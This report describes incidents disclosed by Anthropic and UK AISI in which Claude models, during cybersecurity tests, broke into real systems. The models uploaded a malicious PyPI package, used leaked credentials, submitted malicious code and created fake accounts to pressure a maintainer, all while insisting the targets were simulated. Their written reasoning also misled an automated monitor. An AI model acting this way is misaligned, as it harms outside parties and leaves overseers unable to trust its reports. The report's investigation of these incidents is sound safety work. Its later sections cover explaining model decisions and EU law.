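In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve a piece of secret data. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it open. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of these incidents and a fourth it had found since.

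The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed the package, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model wrote that the internet it was using was a simulation.

Anthropic at first took this reasoning largely at face value. In July, it said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude had written.

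Most of the evidence for this change came from experiments on the transcript. Separate copies of Mythos 5, shown the output of each action on its own, classified 79 percent of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly identified the output as real in its reasoning for only 1 percent of its actions. It could recognise the evidence, but interpreted it differently during the task.

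The researchers also edited the transcript just before the model committed to uploading the package, then let the model continue. When they added signs of a real system, the share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent. But the model acted outside its sandbox in about 45 percent of runs with or without those signs. It dropped the original plan only when a line in the transcript stated that the server was on the public internet. The model's stated belief therefore had some influence on its actions, but seriously doubting that belief did not make it more careful.

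### What the activations added

Anthropic also looked for doubts that Mythos 5 had not written down. One tool, the template lens, measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that precedes a given word. The lens detected words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 percent of token positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, and at 8.2 percent in similar control sentences.

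The second tool was an NLA. The model explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions, and for 44 of these (19 percent) the NLA's descriptions indicated that something was real. For example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout page and entered a test card number, while the NLA described a real checkout page run by the payment company Stripe.

Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own but weakly suggestive that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. The NLA result may be weaker evidence than that. "Real" in a description might only mean that a page had loaded properly. The judgement might also have come from the verbalizer, which starts as a copy of the model and receives one activation without the long argument that led the model to its conclusion. Copies of Mythos 5 that saw the evidence in isolation usually judged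 it to be real. Running the same NLA on exercises in which the internet really was simulated would show how often it wrongly produces this signal.

The NLA also produced descriptions such as "building a justification for continuing" when the model answered questions about whether its actions were harmful. Anthropic found a stable signal of this kind in 103 of the 2,430 answers that denied any harm (about 4 percent). It notes that the model was writing an argument that the environment was simulated, so the NLA may only have been describing that text.

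In a second incident, an unreleased research model used about 50,000 tokens considering whether its internet connection was real, then wrongly decided that it was using a replica. The tools mostly found no hidden doubts, but at one point, after the model had established that its access was real, the NLA repeatedly described it as constructing reasons to carry on. A similar signal appeared in 10 of 210 later answers in which the model said it would not attack a real target but continued anyway. Anthropic found no reliable signal in answers where the model recognised that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison is useful, but because the signal appeared in only about 5 percent of the answers where the model continued, a small comparison group could easily contain none by chance.

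In the third incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and it wrote openly that the company was real. The researchers found, by editing text, that the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission. Adding a domain registration record that showed a years-old business made no difference. Adding a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of runs in which the model touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent, and a more forceful message from the user reduced it to zero.

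Anthropic says it trusts a model's written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. It says it is less certain about edited transcripts and interpretability. That order is surprising after its mistake in July. Edited transcripts test a cause directly, although a model may behave differently in the altered situation.

Mythos 5's written reasoning also misled one of Anthropic's automated monitors, an AI system that reviews transcripts afterwards. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the PyPI incident, but flagged about half when the researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results.

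### From a warning sign to a cause

Anthropic reported that in its audit of Mythos 5 before release, the model sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware these actions were transgressive. But the company says its audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as in the PyPI incident. The activations may have revealed a real tendency, but they didn't show how far the model would go in a long task that it could not complete as intended.

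They also did not show where the tendency came from. Anthropic found no single cause in the training data. Its best evidence came from retraining a partly trained version of Mythos 5 with more exercises, some impossible to complete, that reward a model for respecting limits. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the most biased reasoning, this version averaged about 2.8 and the released model averaged 4.1. Anthropic had left early versions of such exercises out of the final training and now considers that a mistake.

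### Investigations by outsiders

Mythos 5 also acted outside its limits during tests by the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. UK AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to Mythos 5. In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) says this caused no real-world harm.

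Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) investigated this case for the institute in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, using the model's actions, written reasoning and answers to questions. During long tasks, software replaces older parts of a transcript with a summary. The researchers edited such a summary to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue in a simulation.

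After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. With a further section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Its answers to direct questions were therefore a poor predictor of its behavior during the task.

Järviniemi and colleagues also identified bad arguments in the model's answers. For example, it often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained a file of instructions for Claude, although a human programmer who uses Claude would have such a file too. A reader can find this error without access to the model's activations, but can't tell from the text whether the bad argument led the model to attack or whether it would have attacked anyway.

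All the evidence from activations in these cases comes from Anthropic's research on its own models. The company has published the transcript of the PyPI incident, so anyone can check how Anthropic interpreted the model's words, but the transcript does not contain activations. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, independently investigate its four incidents. The agreement gives METR access to transcripts and to Anthropic's employees for an initial eight weeks.

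## What people and the law need from an explanation

Investigators examining a model after an incident mainly want to know what caused its behaviour. People affected by a model's decision usually also want to know whether the decision was right, and what they can do if it was wrong. A faithful explanation gives the causes of an answer, but those causes may have been bad reasons for it. A justification also gives a person grounds to accept, check or contest the answer.

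### A refused loan

Suppose a bank uses a language model to read loan applications and recommend decisions, and the model recommends refusing one. Researchers trace the recommendation, confirm each step by intervention and find that four causes matter. Each raises or lowers a score, and the model recommends refusal when the score is above zero.

| Cause | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Postcode in an area where many borrowers default | +1.8 |
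| Less than a year in the current job | +1.2 |
| Existing debts | +0.5 |
| Income | −2.0 |
| Total | +1.5 |

This trace is accurate, but it doesn't show whether a postcode is an acceptable reason to refuse someone. That depends on whether people in the area default more often than others with the same income and debts, whether the postcode stands in for ethnic origin, and what the law allows. These are facts about borrowers and the law, so a more detailed trace of the network would not reveal them.

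The trace also can't reveal a mistake in the application itself. The applicant has had the same job since 2016 but typed 2026 on the form. The model processed that date correctly, so nothing in its computation looks wrong. The applicant could spot the error immediately, but only if the bank says the date mattered.

Suppose that ten years in a job lowers the score by 0.6. With the correct date, the total would be −0.3 and the model would recommend approval. If a researcher instead removed the job's contribution, the total would be +0.3 and the model would still recommend refusal. This kind of removal, called ablation, shows the result without a particular cause, but the applicant needs to know what the result would be if the facts were different.

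### The applicant, the auditor and the court

An attribution graph can contain hundreds of nodes even after pruning. The applicant needs a short selection from it, in ordinary language, of the causes they could correct or dispute. They also need someone at the bank who can change the decision, because an explanation is of little use if nobody will act on a complaint.

Putting the graph into ordinary language can introduce errors. "Area where many borrowers default" is a label someone gave to a feature. Anthropic's researchers, for example, mislabelled features for addition when they relied on ordinary text examples. If the feature responds to street names in a particular language, the bank's explanation will be false even though every connection in the graph is right. Someone should test the label by changing the postcode and street name separately on copies of the application.

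The bank's auditor needs to know how often the postcode decides the outcome and whether it counts against some groups more than others, which a single trace doesn't show. The auditor could take several thousand past applications, change only the postcode in each and count how many recommendations change. Repayment records would help show whether the postcode predicts anything useful. The auditor doesn't need access to activations for any of this, but the bank must have kept the exact version of the model and the text the model received.

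If the dispute reaches a court, the judge has to decide whether the bank was allowed to use these grounds and whether it gave the applicant the real ones, which is a question of faithfulness. The judge may need to see evidence the bank wants to keep from the applicant, such as how the model works, and may need an expert to assess it.

### When the real cause matters less

People can sometimes justify an answer without knowing how the model reached it. Barez and colleagues discuss a model that reaches a correct diagnosis by copying it from similar cases in its training data, but explains it with textbook medicine. The explanation is unfaithful, but a doctor can compare it with the patient's symptoms and test results to check the diagnosis. They warn that doctors may come to trust such explanations too much, and that the textbook account could hide systematic errors.

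The loan is different because no separate fact, like a disease, would show that the refusal was correct. Whether the refusal was fair depends largely on the grounds the bank used. If the bank blamed the applicant's debts when they had little effect on the decision, the explanation would sound respectable, but the applicant would waste time disputing the wrong thing.

Barez and colleagues argue that we can expect more of a model's explanations than of a person's, even though people also give reasons that are not their real ones. First, in critical fields, other evidence such as official documents and licensing allows us to cross-examine people, whereas researchers often use chains of thought without any such check. Second, we are allowed to inspect a model's activations, but we can't freely inspect a person's thoughts. The first argument is stronger, because permission to inspect activations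 doesn't mean that anyone can yet explain them. It also suggests that banks and hospitals should check a model's stated reasons with the kind of outside checks they already apply to their staff.

### Trust and the ability to catch mistakes

An explanation can make people trust a model more without improving their decisions. Imagine a study in which a model gives 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and people decide which to accept:

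| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 60 | 68 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 20 | 28 |
| Good decisions (right answers accepted plus wrong ones rejected) | 70 | 70 |

With explanations, people accept 96 answers instead of 80, but they don't make more good decisions. This would look like a success in a study that measured only how much people said they trusted the model, or one that used only right answers. To find out whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers have to include wrong answers and compare the results with those of a group that sees no explanations.

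In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) asked people to estimate the probability that a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions were correct. People overestimated the model's accuracy when they saw its usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident, even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers changed the explanations to reflect the model's own confidence, people became better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

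Si and colleagues (2024) found a similar problem in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness – Except When They Are Convincingly Wrong*. Crowdworkers checked factual claims using either a model's explanations or search results. Those who read explanations were faster and about as accurate, but they relied too much on explanations that were wrong. Giving them arguments both for and against each claim reduced this overreliance, but didn't make them clearly more accurate than people who used search results.

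Both studies used explanations that a model wrote in ordinary language. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) compares these with chains of thought and with highlights, which mark the parts of the input that mattered most. One way to make a highlight is to delete or mask a word and measure how much the model's output changes. The thesis treats faithfulness, plausibility and usefulness as separate qualities. It defines a useful explanation as one that helps people achieve a goal, such as making more accurate decisions. It includes a user study of how evidence and explanations help people check a fact-checking model's verdicts.

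Sun also points out that highlighting single words can hide how they interact. In fact-checking, for example, it may matter that a name in the claim matches a name in the evidence, so some methods highlight pairs of words or longer passages. Similarly, if a model assessing a loan compares income with debt, highlighting both numbers would not show the applicant that the ratio was the problem.

None of these three forms is a traced circuit, so the results can't show whether attribution graphs would help people catch mistakes. A fair test would give one group the model's answer, a second group its written explanation and a third a plain-language summary of a tested graph. It would include cases where the graph reveals a bad reason. The summary might not help, because in Karvonen and colleagues' tests, tools for reading activations didn't improve predictions beyond what the transcript alone allowed.

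### How often researchers rely on written reasoning

Researchers who build systems for doctors or lawyers often present the model's chain of thought as its explanation. For example, a system may read a chest scan, estimate the likelihood of lung cancer and write out the steps that supposedly led to its estimate. Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers and found that researchers commonly rely on such text to be a true account of the model.

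The researchers took the most recent papers, from April 2024 to June 2025, that mentioned chains of thought in their abstracts and were at least eight pages long. A program extracted passages from each paper, including every sentence with words related to interpretability, explainability or transparency. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, then sorted the papers into five levels:

| How the paper treats the chain of thought | Share of papers |
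|---|---|
| Makes no claim about interpretability, or mentions it only in passing | 63.1% |
| Presents it to readers as an explanation, but does not depend on it being faithful | 15.2% |
| Depends on it as an account of the model in its main method | 18.6% |
| Depends on it for oversight, safety or deployment | 3.1% |

The last two groups total 217 papers, or 21.7 percent. The share was nearly as high in work on autonomous robots (14 of 37 papers) as in medicine (14 of 35). In law and finance it was 3 of 13, too few papers for a comparison.

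The overall figure of 217 papers out of 1,000 is uncertain. Barez and colleagues classified a random 100 of the papers themselves and disagreed with ten of GPT-4o's findings that a paper depended on faithful reasoning. If that rate held for all 1,000 papers, about 100 of the 217 would be doubtful. Most of the ten disputed papers used chains of thought in their methods, for example as a training signal, but never claimed that the chains explained the model. Some of those methods might still work better with faithful reasoning, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as relying on it.

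Barez and colleagues added automated and manual checks for the three high-stakes fields, which makes the medical figure more reliable, although 35 papers is a small sample. The survey covers research papers, not products, so it does not show how many hospitals use chains of thought in this way.

### The European ruling on automated decisions

European law already gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions. The Court of Justice of the European Union set out what this right means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a mobile phone contract costing €10 a month. The phone company had refused a customer the contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria rated her not creditworthy.

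The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Dun & Bradstreet told the customer that it had given equal weight to certain socio-demographic data about her. It also sent her a score that suggested very good credit, although the phone company had turned her down for bad credit. An Austrian court had already ruled that this information was inadequate, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the company had done enough.

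The customer challenged that decision in a court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to say what the company should disclose. The expert's list included the data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to the customer for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The company would also have to provide a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the result.

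The Court of Justice ruled that people can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula is not enough on its own, and neither is a detailed description of every step, because most people could not understand the decision from either. The right exists so that people can respond to a decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. A company can't avoid this duty by arguing that its system is too complicated.

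The Court required an explanation of the procedure "actually applied", so a reasonable-sounding account of some other procedure would not meet its standard, though the Court did not use the term faithfulness. It said that if the real assessment differed from the one the customer had received, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain how it had reached the real result. A bank that simply asked its language model why it had refused a loan and sent the reply to the applicant would therefore be taking a legal risk.

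The Court also suggested that, in a case like this one, the Austrian court could find it enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the loan, this means telling the applicant what the model would have recommended with a different job history or postcode.

Companies can't refuse to explain a decision just by claiming a trade secret. If a company thinks an explanation would reveal one or expose other people's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. An Austrian law that generally denied access in such cases was incompatible with the GDPR, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

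### Article 86 of the AI Act

The part of the GDPR at issue in that case covers decisions based solely on automated processing. At many banks, an employee makes the final decision after seeing a model's recommendation, and the EU's AI Act creates a right that can apply there too. Under *Article 86*, as published on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk, people can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements.

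The right covers decisions that rely on most of the high-risk systems listed in an annex to the Act, such as those that assess creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The duty to explain falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not on the company that developed it.

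Article 86 doesn't specify what the explanation must contain, as the Austrian social ministry notes in *Enlightenment 4.0*, a manual for businesses. Courts may borrow from the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, since the two rights serve similar purposes, but their wording differs. Article 86's phrase "the main elements of the decision" could include an employee's reasons as well as the basis for the model's output.

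artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives the article's starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the rules for the high-risk systems in the annex, including the rules that classify them as high-risk, until 2 December 2027. It did not list Article 86 among the postponed provisions, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the Act's general starting date did not change.

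Article 86 therefore seems to have applied formally since August 2026, but it depends on a classification that does not apply until December 2027. In practice, people probably can't rely on it before then, although a court could decide otherwise.

Under the amended Act, the rules cover high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private bank that introduced a model in 2026 and did not change its design might never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, though it would still have to follow the GDPR.

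### An explanation that could satisfy both

Neither law requires an account of a model's circuits. Sending the applicant an attribution graph would probably fail the Court's test for the same reason as a description of every step. For the loan, the bank could write something like this:

> Our system recommended refusing your application, and a loan officer followed its recommendation. The system used your income, your debts, your postcode and the date you started your job. Your postcode and your start date counted most against you. If you had started your job in 2016 instead of 2026, or lived in an area with fewer defaults, the system would have recommended approval. You can correct any of this information and ask another officer to review the decision.

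The bank can test most of these statements by changing one fact at a time and running the model again, several times if its answers vary. These tests don't require access to the model's activations, which a bank often lacks when it buys the model from another company. The loan officer would also have to confirm that they had no other reason for the refusal, which no test of the model can establish.

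A bank could still mislead the applicant by giving only some of its reasons. If it mentioned the start date and left out the postcode, every sentence could be correct, but the applicant would not learn the most questionable reason. The Court's ruling makes this harder because the explanation must let people understand which of their data the system used.

Internal evidence would be most useful when changing the application leaves the cause unclear. A new postcode might change the recommendation because the model links the area to defaults, or because it links the area to an ethnic group. A simple test of the postcode could not distinguish these causes, but a court might treat them very differently. The bank could give a trace of the model to the court or the data protection authority, in confidence if necessary, and an expert could intervene on the model to check which link it had used.
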